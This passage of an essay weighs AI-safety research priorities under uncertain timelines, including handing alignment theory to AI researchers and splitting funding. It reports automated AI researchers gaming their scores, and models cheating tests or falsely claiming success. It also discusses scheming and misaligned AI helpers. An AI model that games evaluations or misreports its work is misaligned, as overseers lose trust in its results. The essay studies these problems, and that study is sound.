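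The researchers say they have very little confidence in their numbers. They call several of them "illegible guesses" and write that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have made the 2027 scenario look best. Before doing the calculation, they expected the future to be more valuable with longer timelines. Their agreement on 2035 is also weak evidence, because they discussed their reasoning with each other. They consider their main contribution the idea that the value of preventing takeover depends on what happens afterwards.

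The assumption about near-best futures matters as much as any of the estimates. Someone who mainly wants humanity to survive would see much less difference between a mediocre future and an excellent one. They would value the future similarly in all three scenarios, and their leverage would depend almost entirely on how much they could reduce takeover risk. This would strengthen the case for focusing on early scenarios, for researchers who can start now.

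### Combining leverage with probability

A less likely scenario can deserve more effort in either direction. Take a funder who wants to prevent small groups from seizing power with AI, and who accepts the invented timeline from the start, with a 50% chance of transformative AI by the end of 2035 and a 30% chance after 2045. The funder thinks that a grant would make a future without takeover 1% better if AI arrives early and 2% better if it arrives late, because new laws take time to pass. The chance of avoiding takeover is 60% in the early scenario and 80% in the late one. The expected improvements are

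early: 0.50 × 0.60 × 1% = 0.30%

late: 0.30 × 0.80 × 2% = 0.48%

Late arrival deserves the grant more, although it is less likely.

Now take a researcher with longer timelines, who gives a 30% chance to arrival by 2035 and 60% to arrival after 2045. The researcher works on preventing takeover and could reduce the risk by three units if AI arrives early, but only by one if it arrives late, when many others will be doing similar work. Using Mia's 0.27 for the earlier future and the corrected 0.16 for the later one gives

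early: 0.30 × 3 × 0.27 = 0.24

late: 0.60 × 1 × 0.16 = 0.10

Here early arrival deserves more effort even though it is half as likely. If the researcher could reduce the risk equally in both scenarios, late arrival would deserve slightly more effort. The result therefore depends mostly on how much one person can still achieve in a crowded field.

Leverage also changes how much better than the monitor the theory must be. On Ord's forecast, the theory needed to be worth 2.1 times as much if arrival dates didn't affect leverage. There is a 37% chance of arrival between 2029 and 2036 and a 54% chance of later arrival. If safety work does only half as much good after 2036, the required multiple is

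(0.37 + 0.54 × 0.5) ÷ (0.44 × 0.5) = 2.9

If it does twice as much good after 2036, the multiple falls to just under 1.7. So a fourfold disagreement about late leverage changes the multiple by less than a factor of two, because the monitor can also help if AI arrives late. These comparisons apply only to the next unit of effort, since leverage in a scenario falls as more people prepare for that scenario.

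### Which work to do first

Even if AI arrives late, some safety work is more valuable if done now. Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), begins with a reason to wait, which he calls nearsightedness. The further away a threat is, the harder it is to foresee its form. Someone who spends a decade on one approach to AI safety may find that the danger comes from elsewhere, that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway, or that later tools make the problem much easier to solve.

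Ord gives four reasons to act early in spite of this:

- Changing a field's direction does more good before it has spent years going the wrong way.
- People and organisations that improve their skills early can use them for longer.
- Recruiting and fundraising can produce growth that compounds.
- Some research has serial depth, meaning that each step depends on the one before, so adding people later can't fully make up for lost time.

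He concluded that steering and building the field deserved more attention over the following decade, and that most work on specific problems should come later. He thought it quite plausible that work on specific problems had less than a tenth of the expected value it would have if done later, and that steering or building the field could be ten times as valuable early on. Both figures are guesses. He also accepted that some early research is needed to find out whether a risk is real, attract academics and keep supporters interested.

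The advice depended on how much time seemed to remain. Ord cited expert surveys that put human-level AI 25 to 35 years away, and wrote that an hour of movement building could produce a hundred extra hours of work later. At 20% growth a year, a hundredfold increase takes about 25 years. The same growth multiplies effort by nine over the 12 years to Ord's current median of 2038, and by only 1.4 over two years. Movement building has therefore lost most of its advantage if AI arrives early, but someone preparing for arrival after 2045 has almost as much time as Ord expected in 2014.

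The careers organisation 80,000 Hours still considers fieldbuilding one of the most important careers for reducing AI risk. Its *AI safety fieldbuilding* points to BlueDot Impact, whose small team has helped thousands of people learn about AI safety and look for jobs in it. This example shows that recruiters can reach many people, but it doesn't show how much useful research follows. Now that thousands of junior researchers are entering the field, one more mentor or research manager probably adds more than another introductory course. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* also reports that only 30 to 60 grantmakers work on AI safety worldwide, and that they miss promising projects because they lack time.

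Ord's framework gives reasons both for and against working on agent foundations now. Nearsightedness is a serious problem, because people working on it now may choose concepts that don't fit the AI systems that eventually matter. The best reason to start anyway is serial depth. If a theory needs five discoveries in sequence and each takes three years, a much larger field starting in 2036 would still finish around 2050, unless more people or better tools sped up each step. But Ord was less certain about serial depth than about his other reasons, and the business examples he knew involved delays of only a couple of years. Researchers who use this argument should be able to say which results depend on which earlier ones.

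### If near-term work had almost no chance

Another argument for long-horizon research doesn't depend on late arrival being likely. *If no near-term alignment strategy, research should aim for the long-term* argues that someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe soon, and thinks nothing achievable in the near term can make this less likely, should work on slower projects, even if they will probably come too late. Near-term work would achieve nothing in any scenario, while a slow project could help if AI took longer than expected.

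The conclusion holds even if near-term work has a small chance of success. If the theory has a 10% chance of working and would do as much good as the monitor, it has the higher expected value on Ord's forecast whenever the monitor's chance of working is below

0.10 × 0.44 ÷ 0.91 = 4.8%

On Kokotajlo's shorter timeline, the monitor's chance would have to be below 3%. So the argument works for someone with very short timelines only if they are extremely pessimistic about near-term work.

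Few people have good grounds for giving all near-term work less than a 5% chance of helping. The person who set out the argument doesn't share that premise, and a commenter objected that researchers had barely tried near-term approaches, so nobody could be confident that they would all fail. Researchers have tried many more since, and learning from human preferences has already made commercial models behave better. That method may not be enough to control much more capable systems, but its success makes such a low estimate hard to justify.

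Someone who gives near-term work such a low chance should probably be more pessimistic about the theory too. If they think alignment is too hard for several years of experiments on real systems to help, they have reason to doubt that a small group of theorists will solve it in fifteen years. If the theory's chance of success is 2% instead of 10%, then on Ord's forecast the monitor needs only a 1% chance of working to be the better choice.

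## Handing unfinished research to AI systems

The theory takes fifteen years only if people do all the work themselves. If AI systems could finish it in a year or two, it might be ready even if transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s. Vladimir Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argues that this makes it reasonable to work now on problems that people alone could not solve for decades. The argument has four steps:

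- AI systems will be able to do alignment research before it becomes too dangerous to rely on them.
- Someone has to choose what they work on. If people have no research directions to offer, they must leave more of that choice to the AI.
- People can direct AI better along a line of research that they already partly understand.
- Unfinished theory is therefore worth having even if late arrival is unlikely.

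Nesov mainly has agent foundations and decision theory in mind. Work on interpretability (finding out what happens inside a neural network) or AI control (using models safely even if they are misaligned) could be useful soon, so it can be justified without this argument.

Early human research saves the AI some labour, but that is a minor part of its benefit. If a theory would take people 15 years and AI works ten times as fast, the AI needs 18 months to develop all of it, or about 16 months if people have already done the first two years of work. Those two years matter much more if they change which problem the AI works on or how well it understands the problem.

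### Whether AI can help before it becomes dangerous

Several readers doubted that anyone could trust an AI capable of this research. Haiku objected that the AI would itself be misaligned, and that safety research starts far behind capabilities research and can't overtake it. Kabir Kumar thought Nesov was wrongly assuming that such an AI would have few goals of its own. David Manheim agreed with Nesov and added that superintelligence could still be a long way off when an early form of human-level AI arrives. Aligning that AI wouldn't necessarily make superintelligence safe, so Manheim thinks people undervalue research that would matter in that scenario.

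In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith gives a reason to expect useful help from AIs that have no long-term goals. Much alignment work consists of short tasks, such as running an experiment, looking for bugs or trying to break a security system. On longer projects, people can reward an AI for each step separately, since good work is often easier to recognise than to produce. For example, someone who has no idea how to earn a billion dollars legally within a year might still manage it with an AI that suggests one step at a time, if they can tell good suggestions from bad ones.

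Carlsmith accepts that this fails if people can't recognise the good steps or can't control which goals an AI ends up with. Developers may also train AI to pursue long-term goals because such AI is more useful. But if people merely misjudge the steps, an AI that cares only about its immediate reward will produce plans that look good but don't work, rather than plans for a takeover.

### Experiments with AI alignment researchers

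AI can already do some alignment research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to find ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements, a problem that resembles people supervising AI smarter than themselves. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 meant it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The copies of Claude reached 0.97 in five days, after a combined 800 hours of work that cost about $18,000.

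One of the best methods then failed in realistic conditions. When the researchers applied it to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, it gained half a point, which could have been chance. The agents also cheated in ways none of the researchers had foreseen. Some worked out the correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and seeing whether their score rose.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a broader test on ten known problems, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong). For each problem, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. The agents proposed training methods, applied each one to a small model for about half an hour, and received a score based on three to five benchmarks. The researchers kept one further benchmark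 hidden from the agents. The top-scoring method for each problem also improved the model's result on the hidden benchmark, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the problems, giving each person up to eight hours. For all seven, the agents found a better method than the best human proposal, after an average of 6.4 hours. The agents had an advantage because they could try about 150 methods and learn from the results, while the people had to submit their ideas untested. But an agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person.

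In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on a test of all ten problems, compared with 72% for the released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. This is an encouraging sign that weaker AI can help align its successors, although a model could do well on all ten problems and still be dangerous in some other way.

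Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4% of the 1,601 methods. In most cases, the agent resubmitted the same model for another chance at a higher score. They caution that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, so the low rate doesn't show that people would catch an AI that tried hard to hide its cheating.

### Whether human direction helps

Chen and colleagues tested something close to Nesov's claim about direction. They started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well. Giving five agents five different human ideas made no difference either.

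In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, agents that each received a different, deliberately vague direction improved faster and ended with better results than agents without one, which soon converged on a few approaches. Agents did much worse when Claude wrote a list of specific ideas for them in advance, because they wasted time on the many ideas that sounded sensible but did not work.

Neither result shows that AI can do without earlier human research. All 60 runs that Chen and colleagues compared began with a review of the published literature. When they removed that review from a run on sycophancy, the agents closed 20.7% of the gap to a perfect score instead of 29.4%, though this compares only one run of each kind. The literature also shaped what the agents tried. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods were versions of an already published approach. This roughly matches Nesov's prediction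 that AI will start from the work people have written up.

It also gives some support to Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who replied to Nesov that a flawed theory could entrench bad ideas in later AI research. Suppose a sound theory raises the chance that AI solves the problem from 20% to 30%, and a mistaken one lowers it to 10%. Handing over the theory then helps on average only if it is more likely to be sound than mistaken. Chen and colleagues' agents sometimes dropped the usual method when another one scored better, but agent foundations has no score that would show them a theory is mistaken. Segerie would rather leave future AI a smaller amount of better guidance, perhaps about research methods or how to verify results.

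Segerie also suspects that Nesov's argument appeals to theorists because it justifies what they already do. That is a good reason to examine the argument carefully, but it doesn't make it wrong.

### Who chooses what AI works on

AI systems can't use an unfinished theory unless someone directs them to it. Nikola Jurkovic replied to Nesov that the leaders of AI companies will decide what their AI systems research, or will let the AI decide, so a programme those leaders don't respect will probably be ignored. Jurkovic advises theorists to build credibility now and agree on how their work would make AI safer. Good credentials would also help them get hired if companies need experts to supervise large numbers of AI systems doing research.

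Wentworth disagreed, arguing that no company stays far ahead for long, and that as long as one company sells access to a model close to the best, outside researchers can use it for their own projects. He thinks theorists should instead learn to work productively with AI.

Lucas Teixeira answered that companies control most of the computing power and would keep more of it for themselves once AI could automate research. Outsiders might then work faster than today and still fall behind. Wentworth doubted that alignment research needs much computing power. Thane Ruthenis pointed out that companies might stop selling their best models, for instance if the models became too useful for cyberattacks. If progress sped up enough, even a 90-day delay could leave outsiders with far weaker models than the companies have.

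For theoretical work, current costs support Wentworth's view. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) describes a test in which mathematicians supplied ten research problems whose solutions had never appeared online. For seven of them, at least one of four AI systems produced a solution that experts accepted. The models were publicly available, and each problem cost tens to hundreds of dollars, which a small group of theorists could afford. Access is less certain, because companies already use models that they have not released, including some of those METR studied at Anthropic.

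### Theorems and unfinished theories

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows how much AI can do with a precisely stated problem. Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, developed it with Claude between 6 October and 16 November 2026 (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). The argument builds on a method that mathematicians had used to prove a similar statement about curves over finite number systems. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea for extending the method to the ordinary whole numbers. Earlier that year, Terence Tao had speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050 (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*).

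Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained an expert-vetted statement of the hypothesis. Volunteers confirmed that Alpöge's final theorem matched this statement exactly, and several independent programs checked the proof. These checks established that the proof was correct without anyone having to understand it. Maier reports that nobody, including Alpöge, can yet explain the whole argument, and that a version in ordinary prose ran to over 250,000 pages.

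The field of agent foundations has no equivalent of that vetted statement. In *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair places the field somewhere between science and mathematics. Altair spends much of the time trying to formulate theorems as well as prove them, guided by beliefs about how the ideas might eventually apply to real systems. Altair finds it hard to see how experiments would be relevant.

Suppose someone asks an AI to prove that a system will keep its goals when it rewrites its own program. They first have to define a goal and say what it means to keep one. If they define a goal as a line of code, the AI may prove that the line always survives. The proof checker Lean would accept the proof, but the system could still behave differently after the rewrite, because the rest of the program might no longer use that line. No proof checker can detect this mistake, because the mistake is in the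 definition.

Tao notes that AI systems learned from theories that mathematicians had refined over centuries, and he considers building new theories at least as important as solving problems. AI has far less to learn from in agent foundations. Williams adds that the ability to prove famous theorems may not carry over much beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming.

These limits strengthen one part of Nesov's case. If AI is very good at solving stated problems but much less reliable at deciding what the problem is, a researcher who turns a vague question about goals into a precise one has done something that AI might not do alone. But the same limits also make it less likely that AI could finish a theory whose basic concepts are still in dispute.

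### Checking the results

Mathematicians are already struggling to check what AI produces. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026), an account of AI-guided proofs in one branch of analysis, found that checking proofs was a greater obstacle than generating them. Tao notes that a public database of problems posed by Paul Erdős contains dozens of AI-generated solutions, many of which no expert has volunteered to vouch for. Formal languages such as Lean can relieve much of this burden in mathematics.

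AI systems can do much less for alignment, as *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains. The paper, by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes crisp tasks, where experts can agree on whether an answer is right, from fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge, such as whether a picture contains a bus. Fuzzy tasks are dangerous when people reliably judge them poorly, and alignment research has many of these.

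One difficulty is inferring from tests how a much more powerful system would behave. Researchers can't safely give such a system the chance to cause a catastrophe and watch what it does, so they have to rely on substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models. Another difficulty is combining several pieces of evidence. Suppose each of three tests misses a dangerous system 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three miss it 0.1% of the time. But if half of each test's misses come from an assumption that all three share, they all miss it about 5% of the time, fifty times as often.

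Human researchers make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI's mistakes to be harder to find. Training rewards AI for work that reviewers approve of, so the remaining errors tend to be ones reviewers overlook. Copies of the same model are also likely to share blind spots. Today's models already misreport difficult work. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of attempts.

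Researchers in other sciences correct many of their errors through later experiments. But if alignment researchers wrongly conclude that a system is safe, a company could deploy it, and the harm might come before anyone finds the mistake. Bowkis and colleagues include choosing between research directions among the tasks that people judge badly. That supports Nesov's reluctance to leave the choice to AI, but it also means that human theorists may have chosen badly.

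Checking AI agents' research is still manageable in experiments with clear scores. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying their agents' solutions than they would have needed to invent them. They expect checking to become harder if developers reward AI only for results, and they think the main bottleneck is already moving from having ideas to designing good tests.

### Adding early completion to the expected value

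The possibility of handing work over adds a term to the value of the fifteen-year theory:

expected value = *p* × *V* × [*S*(15) + (*S*(2) − *S*(15)) × *d*]

The new quantity *d* is the chance that, if transformative AI arrives between the end of 2028 and the end of 2041, AI finishes the theory in time because of the work people have already done. The other symbols mean the same as before. The formula counts no benefit if transformative AI arrives before 2029, because people would have had little to hand over by then.

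If AI would have produced the same theory without any human start, that doesn't count towards *d*. The replies to Nesov each bear on one part of it. Suppose there is a 70% chance that AI can do this research before it is too dangerous to use, a 50% chance that someone with access chooses this theory, a 40% chance that AI finishes it and people can check it in time, and a 40% chance that the human start made the difference. Then

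*d* = 0.70 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.40 = 5.6%

These figures are only illustrative, but they show that the probability of several conditions all holding can be small even when each is fairly likely. The table shows how large the theory's value must be, as a multiple of the two-year monitor's, for different values of *d*.

| *d* | Ord | Kokotajlo | LEAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.1 | 3.3 | 1.3 |
| 5% | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.3 |
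| 10% | 1.9 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| 25% | 1.6 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.1 |

Segerie estimates that short timelines make long-horizon research about ten times less useful, which corresponds to a *d* of 10%. Under Kokotajlo's forecast, that value lowers the required multiple from 3.3 to 2.7. Even then, more than four-fifths of the theory's expected value comes from the 15% chance that transformative AI arrives after 2041.

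Early completion contributes more than those later arrivals only when *d* is greater than *S*(15) ÷ (*S*(2) − *S*(15)). This threshold is 43% on Kokotajlo's forecast and 94% on Ord's. On the LEAP forecast, early completion cannot contribute more, because only 25% of the probability falls between 2029 and 2041 and 74% falls later. So Nesov is right that unfinished theory can have value even with no chance of a late arrival, but on most forecasts, most of its value still comes from the chance of having enough time. Someone who is certain that transformative AI will arrive before 2042 and accepts Segerie's estimate should choose the theory only if it would be worth ten times as much as the monitor.

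Better AI researchers can also make human theory less valuable. If AI could produce the whole theory from scratch by 2038, and transformative AI arrived in 2050, a person who started in 2026 would have made little difference. If there is a 50% chance of this whenever transformative AI arrives after 2041, the required multiple rises from 1.9 to 3.4 on Ord's forecast, with *d* at 10%. If AI would also have replaced the monitor in half of those cases, the multiple is 2.6. Either way, the prospect of capable AI researchers makes the theory a worse choice than it would be if people had to do all the work themselves.

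### What to prepare for AI researchers

How much a project loses depends on which parts of it AI will be able to do cheaply. Jurkovic recommends postponing projects that need a lot of engineering. At the rates Chen and colleagues give, 4,000 hours of work would cost $600,000 if people did it and $16,000 if AI agents did. An hour of an agent's work may not equal an hour of a person's, but even if agents needed ten times as many hours, they would cost about a quarter as much. Jurkovic makes an exception for projects where working software may earn a research programme the credibility it needs.

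The same reasoning applies to some theoretical work. A theorist who spends three years proving a clearly stated theorem may be doing work that AI will soon do for a few hundred dollars. Stating the right theorem is a better use of the time. In agent foundations, researchers could write down competing definitions of a goal, with example systems that each definition must classify correctly. An AI could then search for a definition that handles every example, and a person could see where that definition fails. Records of failed approaches would help too, because researchers usually publish only their successes.

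Ways of checking answers gain the most. The commenter Mis-Understandings argued that if AI help is coming soon, people should first prepare a way to verify an approach and find out whether it can work at all. Suppose, in the illustrative calculation, that a clear problem statement raises the chance that someone takes up the theory from 50% to 70%, and a good way to check the answer raises the chance of a usable result from 40% to 80%. Then *d* rises from 5.6% to almost 16%, and the required multiple on Kokotajlo's forecast falls from 2.9 to 2.4.

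Some data also take years to collect, however capable the AI that later analyses them. Another commenter, avturchin, gave the example of ageing research, which requires following the same people for a long time. Alignment researchers could start recording how AI systems' behaviour changes over several years of use. A later AI could analyse these records in days, but it could not recover data that nobody had recorded.

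## Dividing effort between near-term and long-horizon work

A single researcher may have to choose between near-term and long-horizon work, but a field of several hundred people can do both. It usually should, even if everyone agrees which has the higher expected value, because the hundredth person on a problem adds less than the first. People who join later find the most promising ideas taken and wait longer for a supervisor's attention.

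### Splitting 100 researchers

Suppose a funder can assign 100 researchers to near-term work or to long-horizon theory. Each group's output grows with the square root of its size, so four people achieve twice as much as one. Equal-sized groups do equal good if their work is ready in time. On Ord's forecast, near-term work has a 91% chance of that and the theory 44%, so the expected value is

0.91 × √(near-term researchers) + 0.44 × √(theorists)

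Putting all 100 people on near-term work gives an expected value of 9.1, and an even split gives 9.5. The best split, with 81 people on near-term work and 19 on long-horizon work, gives 10.1. At that point, one more person would add about 0.05 in either group, so moving someone from one to the other gains nothing. Even a risk-neutral funder would prefer this split because it has the highest expected value.

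The best number of theorists depends on the forecast and on how quickly returns diminish:

| Forecast | Doubling a group adds 23% to its output | Adds 41% (square root) | Adds 100% (no diminishing returns) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 26 | 19 | 0 |
| Kokotajlo | 15 | 8 | 0 |
| LEAP experts | 40 | 36 | 0 |

The value of the theory matters even more. Assuming Ord's forecast and square-root returns, the best number of theorists rises from 19 to 68 if the theory would do three times as much good as near-term work. The number falls below one if the theory would do equal good but is only one-sixth as likely to succeed.

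Very small groups may not follow the square-root rule. If theorists make progress only in groups of at least ten, the eight that Kokotajlo's forecast supports would achieve nothing. A funder could support ten instead with almost no loss, because the total hardly changes near the best split.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists about 620 people in technical safety, eight of them at organisations devoted to agent foundations. By the same calculation, with square-root returns and Ord's forecast, that split is right if the theory, allowing for its chance of success, is worth about a quarter as much as the other work. If there are actually 40 theorists, it would have to be worth a little over half as much. Many sceptics of agent foundations would put its value lower than that, so the small number of theorists isn't clearly a mistake. The comparison is rough, though, because some of the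 other 600 people also do slow work.

### Hedging against early arrival and betting on it

In his essay for Forethought, Ord describes hedging as giving the early arrival of transformative AI somewhat more attention than its probability alone would justify, because the world is least prepared for it. Betting means acting as though early arrival is certain. Ord wants governments, universities and civil society to hedge more. He thinks the AI safety community already hedges strongly and may have begun to bet, though he isn't sure because nobody can see all of its work.

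Ord told Wiblin that governments are making the bigger mistake. A minister who hears that experts can't agree on a date may feel free to assume the most convenient one. Ord compared the situation to that of a town beside a volcano that might erupt within a year or not for ten. The town needs an evacuation plan in case the eruption comes soon, but it should also start building earthworks to divert the lava. Wiblin added that some officials expect AI soon, but that their expectation has almost no effect on what their governments do.

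How much value a bet loses depends on whether near-term work goes out of date. In the example with 100 researchers, assigning everyone to near-term work loses only about 10% of the achievable value on Ord's forecast, because a monitor built in 2028 is assumed to still help in 2050. If the monitor becomes obsolete after ten years, its chance of mattering falls to 42%, and the same decision loses about 30%. A community that overestimates how long its tools will last can therefore bet on early arrival without intending to.

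Being wrong about timelines can also damage people's credibility. Ord advises against statements that would discredit the safety community if AI turned out to be slow, and against compromising principles to please the people now running the leading companies or governments. Some projects make sense only if there is enough time for them. Ord sees no point in starting a European alternative to American AI if only two years remain, but thinks it could be the most important project of all if there are ten.

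### Who should work on what

A field can be balanced without each person dividing their time. Ord prefers individuals to specialise in one horizon, while the community checks that they haven't all chosen the same one.

The most obvious way to divide the work is by skill. Suppose an engineer could produce 10 units of near-term work or 2 of theory, and a mathematician 3 of near-term work or 7 of theory. The engineer should do near-term work under all three forecasts. For the mathematician, theory has a higher expected value than near-term work under Ord's forecast (3.1 versus 2.7) but a lower one under Kokotajlo's (about 1.0 versus 1.5). The forecast matters most to people who are reasonably good at both.

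Career stage matters for a similar reason. A student who begins a five-year doctorate now has a 75% chance of finishing before transformative AI on Ord's forecast and 32% on Kokotajlo's. Students therefore have more reason than experienced researchers to prepare for late arrival. Greater concern about short timelines was one reason the head of QURI, a small non-profit that builds forecasting tools, gave for leaving in 2026 to work on AI safety at Google DeepMind. Another was a lack of money for computing power. QURI went into maintenance mode when its head left.

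Forethought's leverage estimates suggest that funders have reason to look further ahead than researchers. Many of the field's donors also hold shares in AI companies, which Forethought expects to be most valuable if timelines are short. If transformative AI comes late, those companies are more likely to have crashed or lost their lead. These donors would therefore have the most money when there is the least time to spend it, and may have little left if AI comes late. Selling some of the shares now would reduce that mismatch.

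Forethought also gives examples of projects suited to each horizon. Detailed plans for reducing risk with existing techniques are most useful if transformative AI comes soon. Building a strong AI safety community in China takes longer and is more useful if transformative AI comes late, when China is more likely to lead. Near-term projects still help in late scenarios by training people who can later move to other problems.

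### Whether slow research can wait

A field could put everyone on near-term work now and turn to theory once late arrival looks likely, but on Ord's forecast, waiting until the start of 2037 would lose about a quarter of the expected value of a fifteen-year theory. If work starts today, the theory has a 44% chance of being finished before transformative AI arrives. If the field waits, there is a 54% chance that transformative AI will not have arrived by 2037, and in that case a 60% chance of finishing the theory in time. The overall chance of success after waiting is therefore 32%.

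A shorter delay can still be sensible for someone who is able to do both kinds of work. Compare a researcher who builds two monitors by the end of 2030 and then develops the theory with one who does the theory first:

- Doing the monitors first lowers the theory's chance of being in time from 43.6% to 38.3%.
- It raises the expected number of monitors ready in time from 0.79 to 1.71.

Starting with the theory is better only if a finished theory is worth more than about 17 monitors (0.92 ÷ 0.053), or about 23 on Kokotajlo's forecast. On Ord's forecast, as shown earlier, a theory worth ten monitors is just valuable enough to justify fifteen years of work. The theory is therefore worth doing but should come second in a wide range of cases.

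Some theorists should still work on long-horizon problems now. If everyone did near-term work, moving a few people to theory would lose little and could gain a lot. Theory also depends on knowledge that people pass on in conversation, and a field that stops for a decade may have to rebuild it. A small group can keep that knowledge alive, work out which problems have to be solved first, and train others if signs appear that transformative AI will arrive late.

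### When to spend the money

Funders face the same problem of timing. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, modelled a single funder who starts with $4 billion and wants to maximise the chance that AGI goes well. Each year the funder can spend money on research or on influence over AI developers, or save it. Savings grow by 20% a year at first, slowing towards 8.5%. The simplest version of the research equation is

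yearly growth in research = (spending)^0.3 − 3% of existing research

The exponent of 0.3 means that doubling the yearly budget produces only 1.23 times as much new research, which favours steady spending over a late rush. The 3% is the rate at which old research stops being useful. Influence fades much faster, losing half its value in under three years, and gets more expensive as others compete for it. Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is. The chance of success rises with preparation along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then levelling off. A computer searches for the spending plan with the highest average chance of success across possible arrival dates.

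Cook and Corlouer concluded that funders should spend at least 5% of their capital a year, and up to 35% in some cases. They estimated that funders were actually spending no more than 3%. Assuming safety is of medium difficulty, the best average spending rate for the rest of the 2020s was about 30% a year for a median arrival date of 2030, 12% for 2040 and 10% for 2050. The best plans improved the result by 39%, 15% and 12% respectively, compared with spending a constant 4% a year.

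Cook and Corlouer found that when AGI was likely to come soon, the best plan rarely involved saving for a late arrival. It did so only under particular conditions, such as a very low chance of success now that would rise steeply after a few decades of preparation. When they assumed that research had to proceed in sequence, the best plan called for faster spending, a result they had not expected and could not yet explain.

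Their alternative model more closely matches the choice between long-horizon and near-term work, because it separates things that grow, such as skills, people and trust, from direct work that soon becomes outdated. If the median date for AGI is 2040 or 2050, the funder in this model should at first use no more than about 3% of its capacity a year on direct work. With a median of 2030, this rises to between 5 and 10%. These figures are low partly because the timelines used gave AGI almost no chance of arriving in the first few years.

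The model has about 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook reported spending at least five minutes on each, "sometimes no more". When Cook later allowed for uncertainty in nearly all of them, the best constant spending rate was only 4 to 6% a year. The best plan with one change of rate was to spend about 8% a year until 2030 and 6% afterwards.

Several of the assumptions have aged badly:

- **Money.** More than half of the $32.3 billion that Cook and Corlouer attributed to effective altruist donors belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX collapsed weeks after they published. A poorer funder should generally save more.
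- **Dates.** They cited a Metaculus median of 2040, which has since moved to November 2030. That favours faster spending.
- **Other people's research.** The model leaves out most safety research that the funder doesn't pay for, which Cook and Corlouer considered its biggest weakness. Companies and governments now pay for much more of it.
- **Last-minute research.** Some versions include a "fire alarm", a clear warning shortly before AGI arrives. Cook assumed that doubling the money available then would produce only about 3.5% more research. AI agents that can run alignment experiments for a few dollars an hour make that figure look much too low.

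The prospect of cheap AI researchers is a reason to save more money for later, but not to stop spending now. In the model, a fire alarm that let the funder spend 10% of its money over six months improved the result by 36% and raised the optimal spending rate before the alarm. Earlier work gives people something to build on when the alarm comes. The exact percentages no longer apply to today's funders, but the argument against leaving nearly all the money invested still holds.

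### Signs that should change the split

The best split will change as evidence comes in about when transformative AI will arrive and how research is progressing. The table lists signs that people outside AI companies could at least partly observe.

| Sign | Shift effort towards | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in the largest training runs slows while AI research still needs people | Long-horizon research | The yearly chance of arrival probably falls |
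| AI completes whole research projects at leading companies without human help | Near-term work | Arrival would probably come sooner |
| AI agents match recent human inventions in machine learning | Near-term work | Needing rare ideas becomes a weaker reason to expect delay |
| The United States and China agree on a verifiable moratorium that also limits stocks of chips | Long-horizon research | It could add decades, unlike a pause of a few months |
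| War cuts off the supply of advanced chips | Theory that doesn't depend on current models | Researchers would have more time, and AI designs might change |
| A new design replaces the transformer | Work that applies to many designs | Existing tools may stop working, whatever happens to the date |
| A developer adopts a method that came from theory | Long-horizon research | Similar theory looks more likely to succeed |
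| A theory programme keeps missing its own intermediate goals | Near-term work, or a different theory | The programme looks less likely to succeed |
| New researchers go almost entirely into near-term work | Long-horizon research | One more person adds less where many already work |

Another record on a mathematics or programming benchmark should change the split very little, since such records are weak evidence about late arrival.

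*How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) models how much a funder gains by revising its spending plan when its timelines change. The revision improves the result by 40% for a funder who was almost certain of medium timelines but comes to believe in short ones, and by only 20% for a funder who moves from short to medium timelines. Planning for too much time is therefore the worse mistake in this model, which supports some hedging towards early arrival.

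Even a funder who switches from Ord's forecast to Kokotajlo's should move only 11 of the 100 researchers. A researcher who changes fields after every month of surprising news won't finish the monitor or the theory. The funder can usually respond to such news by changing what new recruits work on, and move established researchers only when several independent signs agree.

### What institutions have done

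The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), founded in 2000, did more than any other organisation to establish agent foundations, which became its focus in 2013. From 2017 it concentrated on a research programme that involved more engineering, but in 2020 its leaders judged that this programme had "largely failed". Its January 2024 strategy update made policy and public communication its main priorities (MIRI, 2024). MIRI had become more pessimistic that technical research would succeed in time unless governments gave the field longer. In autumn 2023, it polled most of its researchers on how long AGI would take to arrive, and the median estimate was nine years.

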